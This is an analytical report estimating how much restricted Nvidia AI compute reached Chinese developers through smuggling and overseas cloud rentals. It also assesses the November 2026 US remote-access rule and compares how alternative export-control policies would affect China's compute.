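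More recent reports have strengthened suspicions about Megaspeed but give no number of chips. In late November, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang). Days later, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said that a server found in Shanghai with banned chips was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

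### Why the detection rate matters so much

The list of allegations includes chips that may never have reached China and leaves out smuggling that nobody has discovered. Epoch AI corrects for both:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI first allows for doubts about the two large cases. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Using the midpoints reduces the estimate from 282,000 H100e to about 192,000. Epoch AI then assumes that reports are about 80 percent accurate overall, which leaves 154,000.

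The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that prosecutors or journalists have discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10 to 80 percent for this rate, though a note puts the upper end at 60 percent. Applying each rate to the 154,000 H100e gives:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|
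| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 620,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate reproduces nearly all of that range. Better evidence about how many cases remain hidden would therefore narrow the range much more than better evidence about the known cases.

Epoch AI chose a detection rate of 25 percent partly by analogy with other crimes. Researchers estimate that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects investigators to detect chip smuggling more often than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. This is a good reason to think the rate is higher than for drugs, but it doesn't show that the rate is near 25 percent.

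The detection rate may be low because the US government has limited resources for enforcement. According to CNAS, BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia in 2024, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. However, the size of the known cases suggests that the rate is higher. If it were 25 percent, about 460,000 H100e of smuggled compute would have gone undetected, more than three times everything alleged in the Supermicro case. Smugglers could have moved that much in many small shipments, but several more operations on Supermicro's scale would be hard to hide because each would involve billions of dollars of servers.

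The method also magnifies any mistake about a known case. Each alleged H100e that Epoch AI counts adds 3.2 H100e to the total, because 0.8 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2. If Nvidia is right that none of Megaspeed's chips are missing, the simplified estimate falls from 620,000 H100e to about 435,000. If all 50,000 of those chips, equivalent to 111,000 H100e, reached China, the estimate rises to 790,000.

According to a report that Grunewald cites, two people who know Megaspeed's founder said she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, through which Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. Grunewald notes that some of these may be the same chips that Megaspeed bought. If the allegation is true and at least 190,000 of the chips are not already on Epoch AI's list, the number of chips on the list would more than double. But the estimated total should not double, because discovering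 such a large operation would also mean that investigators had detected a larger share of smuggling than Epoch AI assumed.

### What documents and seizures reveal

Investigators who use only public documents find very few of the smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025.

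The universities paid $1.7 million, or about $30,000 a chip. The 50 shipments were worth $13.4 million, so at that price they contained roughly 450 chips. Together, that is about 500 chips, or about a thousandth of the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in through 2025.

C4ADS counted only chips named in the records it could obtain, and buyers often hide their purchases, so its much lower count does not show that Epoch AI's estimate is a thousand times too high. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that universities hide the chips in large orders for many products and buy through regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products. The records are good evidence of how some buyers obtain chips, but are of little use for estimating the total.

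Seizures are also small. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers that the sender had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). If each held eight chips, the servers would have contained 576. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips in 2025, or about 770 a day, so this seizure would have stopped less than a day's smuggling at that rate.

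### The estimate from sellers in China

Epoch AI made its second estimate by multiplying the number of sellers by their sales, as Grunewald and Fist had done. It kept their range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to between 20 and 200 for 2025, because journalists had reported less about the market that year. It also allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in China in that period, and that one dealer accounted for almost $400 million.

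Some companies probably arrange their own smuggling instead of buying from dealers. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and raises its estimate to 700,000 H100e to account for the rest, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The Financial Times figure equals about 24,000 chips in roughly three months. At that pace, about 100,000 chips would be sold in a year, a little over a third of Epoch AI's total for 2025. The newspaper presumably did not find every seller, but most of Epoch AI's estimate, too, consists of sales nobody has observed.

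Epoch AI's final figure of 660,000 H100e comes from averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the one based on known cases. It is higher than the simple average of the two medians (530,000 and 700,000), which is 615,000, because Epoch AI averages the results of individual simulation runs and then takes the median. Each estimate has a few runs with very large totals, and averaging lets those totals affect more of the combined results, which raises the median.

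Averaging the two estimates also narrows the uncertainty, giving a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. The average can be extremely low or high only if both estimates are far off in the same direction, which is unlikely if their errors are unrelated. However, the estimates share some evidence. Five of the known cases also appear in Epoch AI's evidence about sellers, and some of the servers the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than this interval.

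At the top of the interval, smuggling would have supplied more AI compute than legal imports and Chinese factories combined, and at the bottom about a quarter as much.

### Why agreement between the estimates proves little

The three best-known estimates seem to support one another:

| | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | Total through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | not estimated | not estimated |
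| ChinaTalk | uses the CNAS estimate | 216,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 663,000 |

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk projected the CNAS estimate for 2024 forward to 2025, and Epoch AI took its range of sellers and most of its assumptions about their sales from the CNAS model. If CNAS greatly overestimated how many chips a typical seller moves, all three totals are probably too high.

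Epoch AI's count of known cases is the most independent evidence because it starts from charges and investigations instead of the number of sellers. Its result is close to the estimate based on sellers, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because a different detection rate could have put the result almost anywhere from 190,000 to 1.5 million H100e, and Epoch AI chose the rate after the CNAS model was public.

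According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, its estimate of the total smuggled through 2025 is 23 percent higher than the combined CNAS and ChinaTalk estimate when measured in chips, but 47 percent higher in H100e. The gap is wider in H100e because the estimates assume different mixes of chips. Epoch assumes that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, while ChinaTalk assumed a larger share of H100s. Epoch's assumption fits the Supermicro allegations and the Financial Times' report that Nvidia's B200 had become the most sought-after model.

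### Gaps in the trade statistics

Trade statistics offer a more independent check because two governments record the same shipments. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Isabel Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, which is $3.2 billion more than the $0.6 billion of server exports to China that Malaysia recorded.

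Smuggling could easily produce such a gap. Malaysia has required permits to export American AI chips since 2025, so a smuggler needs to deceive its customs officers. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted another $12.2 million of servers that the sender had declared as electrical components (Associated Press, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Once the chips reach China, the importer has less reason to lie, because Chinese law does not prohibit selling them. Malaysia would then record too few server exports, while China would record the imports correctly.

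If the entire gap were smuggled AI servers at the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 a chip, it would amount to 102,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's total through 2025, which is a plausible share for one route.

The gap also has innocent explanations. Chinese customs officers record the country where a product was made, while exporting countries record where they ship it. If a factory in Malaysia sends ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which then sells them in mainland China, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. Import values also usually include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, but this would explain only a small part of the gap.

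Malaysia makes enough servers for these indirect sales to matter. TrendForce (2025) reported that Supermicro's new plant in Johor, Malaysia, could ship up to 5,000 racks a month. If the plant shipped that many every month of 2025, the gap would equal only about $53,000 per rack. A modest share of the plant's output, shipped legally through other countries, could therefore account for the whole gap.

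The origin rule also makes it harder to tell which chips the gap contains. If a smuggler brings a server made in Taiwan through Malaysia, Chinese customs should record it as Taiwanese, so it should not count towards the $3.8 billion. Some importers may declare the wrong origin, but the gap could still miss much of the smuggling through Malaysia and include legal sales of servers made there.

Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis make a similar comparison for Taiwan and find that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. They acknowledge that this ratio reflects the same difference in recording methods. Their category also includes ordinary servers, which Chinese companies can legally buy. The ratio could therefore be very large without any smuggling if most of the legal trade passes through other countries.

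The evidence on prices is stronger. Servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, and that average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less. Eight licensed H200s cost about $216,000 before the rest of the server, and a B300 server has a US list price of around $550,000. An average near $400,000 therefore suggests that many of the units are AI servers. The main doubt is whether customs officers sometimes count a whole rack as one unit, because a rack of ordinary servers could also be expensive.

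Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If all of it were servers with eight chips at $400,000 each, China would have received 220,000 chips, or about 500,000 H100e if they were all Blackwells. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 480,000 H100e for 2025. The actual number is probably lower, because some of the $11 billion must have been for ordinary servers. But smugglers may have moved many more chips under false labels, and these figures don't include those chips.

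### Converting 1.5 gigawatts into chips

SemiAnalysis's own estimate is much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) first gave this figure in November. The estimate excludes the H20 and other chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules.

The number of chips depends on how much power each one uses:

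chips = 1.5 million kilowatts ÷ kilowatts per chip

| Assumed power per chip | Basis | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | Tom's Hardware's conversion | 1.5 million |
| 1.25 kilowatts | Servers in the Supermicro case | 1.2 million |
| 2 kilowatts | Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks | about 750,000 |

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* implies the highest figure, equating 1.5 gigawatts with up to 1.5 million chips. That is probably too many, because a server also needs power for its ordinary processors, memory, networking and fans. The Supermicro servers are a better guide. If 80,000 chips needed at least 100 megawatts, each used at least 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million chips. If the mix of models matched the one in Epoch AI's estimate, those chips would provide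 about 1.7 million H100e.

Epoch AI's count stops at the end of 2025, so another ten months of smuggling expl ​ains part of the difference. If smuggling continued at its 2025 pace, the total would have risen from 466,000 chips to roughly 710,000 by mid-November 2026. That is close to the number SemiAnalysis's figure implies at 2 kilowatts per chip, but 1.2 million would be about 70 percent higher.

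Outsiders cannot easily check the 1.5-gigawatt figure because it comes from a database that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The firm says it tracks where every AI chip is made and where it goes, and consistently sees more chips leaving factories than it can find in data centres outside China. This method has the advantage of not requiring a guess about how many smugglers investigators have caught.

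But this method counts the chips in any data centre that SemiAnalysis overlooks as smuggled. If SemiAnalysis missed just 5 percent of the world's 20 million or so H100e, it would count a million as smuggled even if none had gone to China. Chips in warehouses or awaiting installation could be miscounted in the same way. SemiAnalysis says it also has private sources, which may rule out some of these errors, but without seeing them it is hard to give its estimate of 1.5 gigawatts much more weight than Epoch AI's.

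### Evidence from prices and plans

Chinese developers want more restricted chips than they could get without large-scale smuggling or many more licences. Quartz reported that in 2025 companies planned to install more than 115,000 of them in about three dozen data centres in China's western deserts, though the US government had not licensed the sales. The plans do not show that the companies obtained the chips, but they make smuggling totals in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

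Prices suggest that smuggling met demand more easily in 2024 than it does now. CNAS found that smuggled chips that year cost little more than legal chips in the United States and arrived within weeks. In 2026, B300 servers in China cost almost twice their US list price, and the price of H200 servers there roughly tripled within a year.

The price increases could mean that smugglers are bringing in fewer chips, perhaps because the Supermicro charges disrupted an important route, or that demand has grown faster than they could supply it. The increases alone don't show which. In November, Malaysia announced a review of past AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). If the review leads to stricter checks and prices in China then jump while demand is steady, that would be good evidence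 that Malaysia had been a major route.

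## How much compute Chinese firms rent abroad

Chinese developers can rent Nvidia's best chips in data centres in Malaysia and other countries. The best estimates put this rented compute at around 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in 2026. The Institute for Progress expected this amount to nearly triple in 2027, but in November 2026 the US government began requiring licences for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

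### Why renting was legal

US export controls apply to the movement of goods, software and technology, and for years BIS did not count computing power as any of these. In a January 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, it said that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that Nvidia was not allowed to sell them.

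Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the buyer operates elsewhere. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), BIS restated this in May 2026 to remove doubts about whether the requirement still applied. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian or American company in Malaysia.

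Renting also had advantages over buying licensed H200s. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) pointed out that rentals had no limit per customer and included Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could not buy at all.

Some past arrangements are open to legal challenge. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. Renting chips abroad also never gave anyone the right to move them to China, which investigators suspect happened at Megaspeed.

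### Two shortfalls

Renting chips abroad reduces Chinese developers' shortfall but doesn't increase the number of chips in China. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e includes about 1 million abroad. If Chinese developers wanted 5 million, they would be 2.2 million short counting the chips abroad, and about 3.2 million short counting only those in China.

The smaller figure is better for judging what models Chinese companies can build now, and the larger one for judging how vulnerable they are to another government cutting off their access to rented chips. Renting does not make China more self-sufficient, because nearly all the rented chips are American designs.

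Chinese companies train models on rented chips, as Caijing reported in August. ChinaTalk doubted that they could use the chips for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances, but this is probably wrong. The chips in a training run must exchange results quickly with one another, and they can do that inside one Malaysian data centre while the developers work in Beijing. A reader who commented on the article made a similar objection to ChinaTalk's reasoning and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. ChinaTalk's doubt is more reasonable for compute scattered over many sites, since each site may have too few chips for a large run.

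### Adding up known clusters

ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated remote access by listing the data centres that Chinese companies are known to use and giving each a range of possible sizes. Some ranges are narrow, because companies such as INF Tech have confirmed chip counts. For Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, he relied on tender documents and other reports. He then multiplied the total by an uncertain factor to allow for undiscovered rentals. The result was a central estimate of about 1 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

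The most uncertain single site is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance. According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is Oracle's largest customer. In early 2026, the cluster, the two companies' largest in Southeast Asia, was on course to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. At 8-bit speeds, that would be about 600,000 H100e, as much as the low end of Zakaria's range for all remote access. A delay there could therefore change the national total substantially.

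Zakaria knows least about "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. He had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for compute, but he didn't know how many neoclouds had agreed. His allowance for undiscovered rentals has to cover all the deals that resulted, so the true figure could lie outside his interval if neoclouds rent to Chinese customers much more often than he assumed.

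### Why one upper bound is 9 million

Cassia King's range is far wider, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100e, because its two ends measure different things. The lower bound adds up rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper bound is all the compute that cloud companies could have rented to anyone. She reached it by starting with the chips that major American designers sold from 2022 to 2025 and removing those that were not available:

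| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| All chips sold | 20 million |
| Leave out sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Leave out compute set aside for leading US AI developers | 11 million |
| Sort out the smaller buyers that Epoch AI groups as "other" | 9 million |

For the true figure to be 9 million, Chinese companies would have to rent every one of these chips, leaving none for any other cloud customer in the world. They would also need enough work for the chips to do, and even the most extreme combination of Nick Corvino's assumptions about Chinese workloads gives a total of 7.2 million H100e, including the chips in China.

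King thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000 if the reports are accurate, well below the upper bound and about 7 percent of the rentable chips. She argues that public data on chip sales cannot rule out a much larger number, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

The lower bound could also be too high. Press reports often give a data centre's planned size, so a total based on them can include chips that have not arrived. King's and Zakaria's figures also draw on reports about some of the same projects, and if those reports exaggerate, both estimates are too high.

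King calculates that 670,000 H100e would increase China's compute by more than 60 percent, which implies that China itself has only about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar total for legal imports and Chinese-made chips, so King seems to have left out smuggled chips. The increase would be 37 percent using ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e for all chips in China.

### Comparing shares and forecasts

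Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that data centres abroad supply roughly 30 percent of the compute available to Chinese firms, according to Kok and colleagues. The Institute for Progress puts the share at 24 percent for the end of 2026, and ChinaTalk puts it at 36 percent for the spring. Both shares represent about 1 million H100e, but the institute's is lower because it counts many more chips inside China.

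| Estimate | Date | Rented compute (H100e) | Share of Chinese developers' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | Spring 2026 | 1.03 million (0.6 to 1.8 million) | 36% |
| King | May 2026 | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end | not estimated |
| Hutong Research | November 2026 | not given | about 30% |
| Institute for Progress | End of 2026 | 1.0 to 1.1 million | about 24% |
| Institute for Progress, without the new rule | End of 2027 | 2.8 million | 32% |

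Hutong's share can be turned into a number of chips only by assuming how much compute China has at home:

rented compute = compute in China × share ÷ (1 − share)

If 30 percent of Chinese firms' compute is abroad, as Hutong estimates, then ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million H100e in China implies about 780,000 abroad, and the institute's figure of 3.5 million implies 1.5 million. Hutong's estimate is therefore compatible with the others, but adds little evidence about how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad.

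The institute's forecast for 2027 implied an increase of about 1.8 million H100e in a year, twice what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Nvidia could easily have supplied that many chips, which equal about 8 percent of its expected 2026 output. They would have needed roughly 1.5 gigawatts at the power use of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, so the forecast depended on how fast companies could build data centres in Southeast Asia and fill them with Chinese customers. ServerNews reported that the institute was also arguing for tighter limits on Chinese access to foreign clouds, and a fast-growing total supports that argument.

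### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final rule", which applies while the public can still comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

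*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS, 2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a "significant volume" of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule does not make cloud computing itself an export. BIS decides each licence application case by case.

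A server maker would need a licence to ship chips to a Malaysian company that had already agreed to rent 10,000 of them to Tencent. If the Malaysian company signed the contract after the chips arrived, it would need the licence instead, because the rule also covers changes in how a data centre uses its chips.

A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The rule also covers indirect access, so renting through a middleman does not avoid it. Data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

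#### The threshold

A volume is significant if its total processing performance (TPP) exceeds 12 million. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 H100s

For the much faster B300, the limit is about 200 chips, or fewer than three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network.

A company renting 758 H100s, just under the limit, could still do useful work. In about five months, it could use as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for training V3. But training a model that needs 10^26 operations would take it around 12 years, even at the 34 percent of peak speed that *SLAI T-Rex* reports reaching on Huawei's chips. Chinese companies also could not keep all their rented compute by splitting it among data centres. If the limit covers all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, renting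 1 million H100e would require more than 1,300 unconnected data centres.

#### High-risk countries and exemptions

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers there to be too high a risk that chips will be diverted from these countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence to supply large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

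Recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in shopping apps, are exempt from the remote access requirement. The exemption could be hard to enforce, because a company can use the same chips to recommend videos and to run a language model. The data centre's operator would need to know what its customer is running.

The two requirements combine in different ways:

| Arrangement | Is a licence needed? |
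|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys chips to rent 5,000 H100e to Alibaba | Yes, because of both the customer and the country |
| A Malaysian company buys chips for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American company puts chips in Malaysia for non-Chinese customers | No, if the required reports are made |
| The same American company rents 5,000 H100e to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary | Yes, because of the customer |
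| A Japanese data centre rents 500 H100e to Alibaba and has no other Chinese customers | No, because the volume is below the limit |

Data centres that already supplied large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that don't "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that needs a steady supply of new Nvidia chips, but it may matter less to one that has all the chips it wants. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December to finish, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026).

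Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face penalties such as import restrictions and tighter controls on chip exports to their countries. To improve enforcement, the US plans to increase the number of its export control officers abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 at the end of 2026 and 65 a year later, if Congress funds the increase, according to 정.

#### The gap inside the United States

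Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This is probably because the rule applies to exports and transfers of chips, and a chip that stays in the United States is not exported.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS control remote access directly, without relying on the movement of chips. That could close the gap and strengthen the legal basis for the government's authority over cloud companies. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, including this bill.

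### What has happened so far

The clearest early effects are on new data centres. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At about $53,000 per B300, the loan would pay for roughly 9,000 chips, or 22,000 H100e. 정 reports that the Emirati company DAMAC cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. DAMAC has reportedly supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing capacity.

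Nvidia has also told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to press reports cited by both 정 and Nanos and colleagues. Nanos and colleagues add that Dell and Supermicro reportedly cannot fill existing orders from the region. These halts go further than the rule, which allows shipments under licence and exempts American companies. They therefore also delay data centres for non-Chinese customers, so counting undelivered servers would overstate how much compute Chinese developers have lost.

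Companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business since the rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. If all that money had bought B300s, it would have paid for about 240,000 of them, or 570,000 H100e. That is about a third of the growth in rented compute that the Institute for Progress had projected for 2027. The real loss is probably smaller, because cloud contracts also pay for buildings, electricity and profit, and some of the delayed business may go ahead.

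Chinese developers may not yet have lost much of the compute they were already renting. Existing contracts can run until February, and BIS may license some of them. Some data centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, which suggests they don't expect to get licences. Selling the chips legally may be difficult, because a transfer within one of the five high-risk countries now needs a licence unless the buyer is American. Some owners might sell to smugglers instead. Chinese developers would then replace some of their rented compute with smuggled chips, and the rule would reduce their total compute by less.

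### What companies and analysts expect

The warnings about Chinese AI models are mostly forecasts. Tencent has warned that its Hunyuan model may be delayed, and Alibaba has warned that it may cut its data centre plans. Benjamin Ho of Maybank predicts that Chinese companies will release new models much more slowly and that the effect will worsen over the coming months. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) also expect slower progress in the short term and more pressure on Beijing to develop its own chips.

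Moonshot AI has made the most specific forecast, saying that losing access to foreign compute would lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year, according to a Reuters report that 정 cites. If each model needs the same amount of compute and nothing else delays the work, this implies that Moonshot gets at least half of its training compute abroad. But newer models usually need more compute, so the delay could also reflect growing needs.

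The same report describes Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, as struggling to complete GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. The model may already be delayed, but the rule is unlikely to be the main cause, because it took effect late in the month and left existing contracts in place. Chinese companies were already scrambling for capacity abroad before BIS announced the rule, so the delay is better evidence of the earlier shortage than of the rule's effect.

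SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to start training models in China and running them abroad, the reverse of the arrangement Caijing described. The threshold makes this plausible because a few hundred chips can serve users on their own, so a company could spread that work over many small rentals, while a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place. But the change would move training onto smuggled Nvidia chips or onto Huawei chips, which are less suited to training.

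### What reports from cloud companies would reveal

BIS already collects some information about remote users. The January 2026 rule on H200s requires applicants to list remote users based in China or owned by Chinese companies (Federal Register, 2026). This helps little in estimating how much compute Chinese companies rent in total, because it covers only the chips in those applications, and most of the rented compute is on other chips.

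A more useful system would require every large cloud company to report who ultimately owns each Chinese customer, what type and number of chips the customer rents, and where those chips are. Analysts could then test Zakaria's allowance for undiscovered rentals by comparing the reports with the projects known from the press. They would no longer need King's upper bound for the companies that reported, but the amount of compute rented from companies outside the system would still be uncertain. Matching the reports to the serial numbers of installed chips would also show whether any chips were missing from the data centres that claimed to be renting them out.

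Reports of chip-hours would show how heavily Chinese developers use their rented chips, which a count of chips cannot. Companies that pay rent have a good reason to keep their chips busy. Suppose Chinese developers use half of their rented chips at any time but only a fifth of those in China, the share Corvino assumed for the whole fleet. On ChinaTalk's totals, 513,000 H100e would then be in use abroad and 364,000 in China. Rented chips would make up 36 percent of the fleet but supply 58 percent of the compute used, so losing them would hurt Chinese developers much more than the count of chips suggests.

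## How different US policies would change the gap

The effect of an export control is the difference between two futures: the compute Chinese developers would have without the control and the compute they would have with it. Counting chips before and after a rule takes effect does not measure this. China's total will grow under most US policies, so a control can work well even if Chinese developers end the year with more compute than they started with. Buyers who lose one source also turn to others:

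effect of a control = compute it cuts off − compute buyers obtain elsewhere instead

China's present mix of sources partly reflects earlier switching of this kind. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips rented them. In December 2025, Tencent arranged to use 15,000 B200s, or about 34,000 H100e, through a Japanese cloud company under a contract worth $1.2 billion (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The same source counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

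Buyers can also act before a rule is announced. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS announced its rule on remote access, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to rent chips abroad because they feared a bill on remote access that the House of Representatives had already passed. The expectation of a crackdown probably raised rentals just before the rule, so comparing rentals before and after the rule would exaggerate its effect.

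Developers can also partly compensate for having less compute. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months. The institute attributes much of this to distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. A policy that doubled the compute gap would therefore not necessarily double China's lag in models.

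### Removing one source at a time

The Institute for Progress's figures can be used to estimate each source's contribution. The institute expected Chinese developers to have 4.6 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which 24 percent would be rented abroad and 22 percent smuggled. Before the November rule, it projected 8.8 million for the end of 2027, with 2.8 million accessed remotely and about 65 percent from American-designed chips. Most of the remaining entries can be found by subtraction, assuming that all the rented chips are American designs and that legal imports totaled about 0.5 million H100e by the end of 2026.

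| Source (million H100e) | End of 2026 | End of 2027, on earlier trends | Added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| American chips in China | 1.5 (1.0 smuggled, 0.5 legal) | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Chinese-made chips | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.2 |

Ending remote access would take away compute that Chinese developers already use. If all remote access stopped at the end of 2026, their total would immediately fall from 4.6 million to 3.5 million H100e. The institute estimates that the United States uses about eight times as much compute as China, or about 37 million H100e. The ratio would therefore rise from 8 to about 10.5, or to nearly 11 if American developers rented all the chips that Chinese developers lost.

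Ending smuggling on the same day would leave the ratio at 8, because the million smuggled H100e already in China would keep working. It would only stop more from arriving. If smuggling had never happened, China would have had 3.6 million H100e.

By the end of 2027, both policies would have had a year to take effect:

| Policy during 2027 | Chinese developers' compute if they replace nothing | If they replace half |
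|---|---|---|
| Earlier trends continue | 8.8 million H100e | 8.8 million |
| Remote access ends | 6.0 million | 7.4 million |
| Smuggling and legal imports end | 7.4 million | 8.1 million |
| All three end | 4.6 million | 6.7 million |

If all three were closed and nothing replaced them, Chinese developers would end 2027 with the same 4.6 million H100e they had a year earlier, because new chips from Chinese factories would just offset the lost rentals.

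The 50 percent replacement rate is only an illustration, but it is much more plausible if one source closes than if all three do. If only remote access ended, companies could buy more smuggled chips or ask for more H200s. If Beijing let them in, the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could replace more than half of the 1.1 million H100e that Chinese developers now rent. If every foreign source closed, Chinese factories would have to make an extra 2.1 million H100e to replace half of the lost supply. That is nearly twice what they were otherwise expected to produce in 2027, and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory makes such an increase very unlikely.

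Closing several sources at once can reduce China's compute by more than the sum of closing each alone, because the usual replacements would be gone too. In the table, if companies replace half of what they lose, ending remote access reduces their compute by 1.4 million H100e and ending new American shipments reduces it by 0.7 million, which adds up to 2.1 million. Ending everything at once could reduce it by up to 4.2 million.

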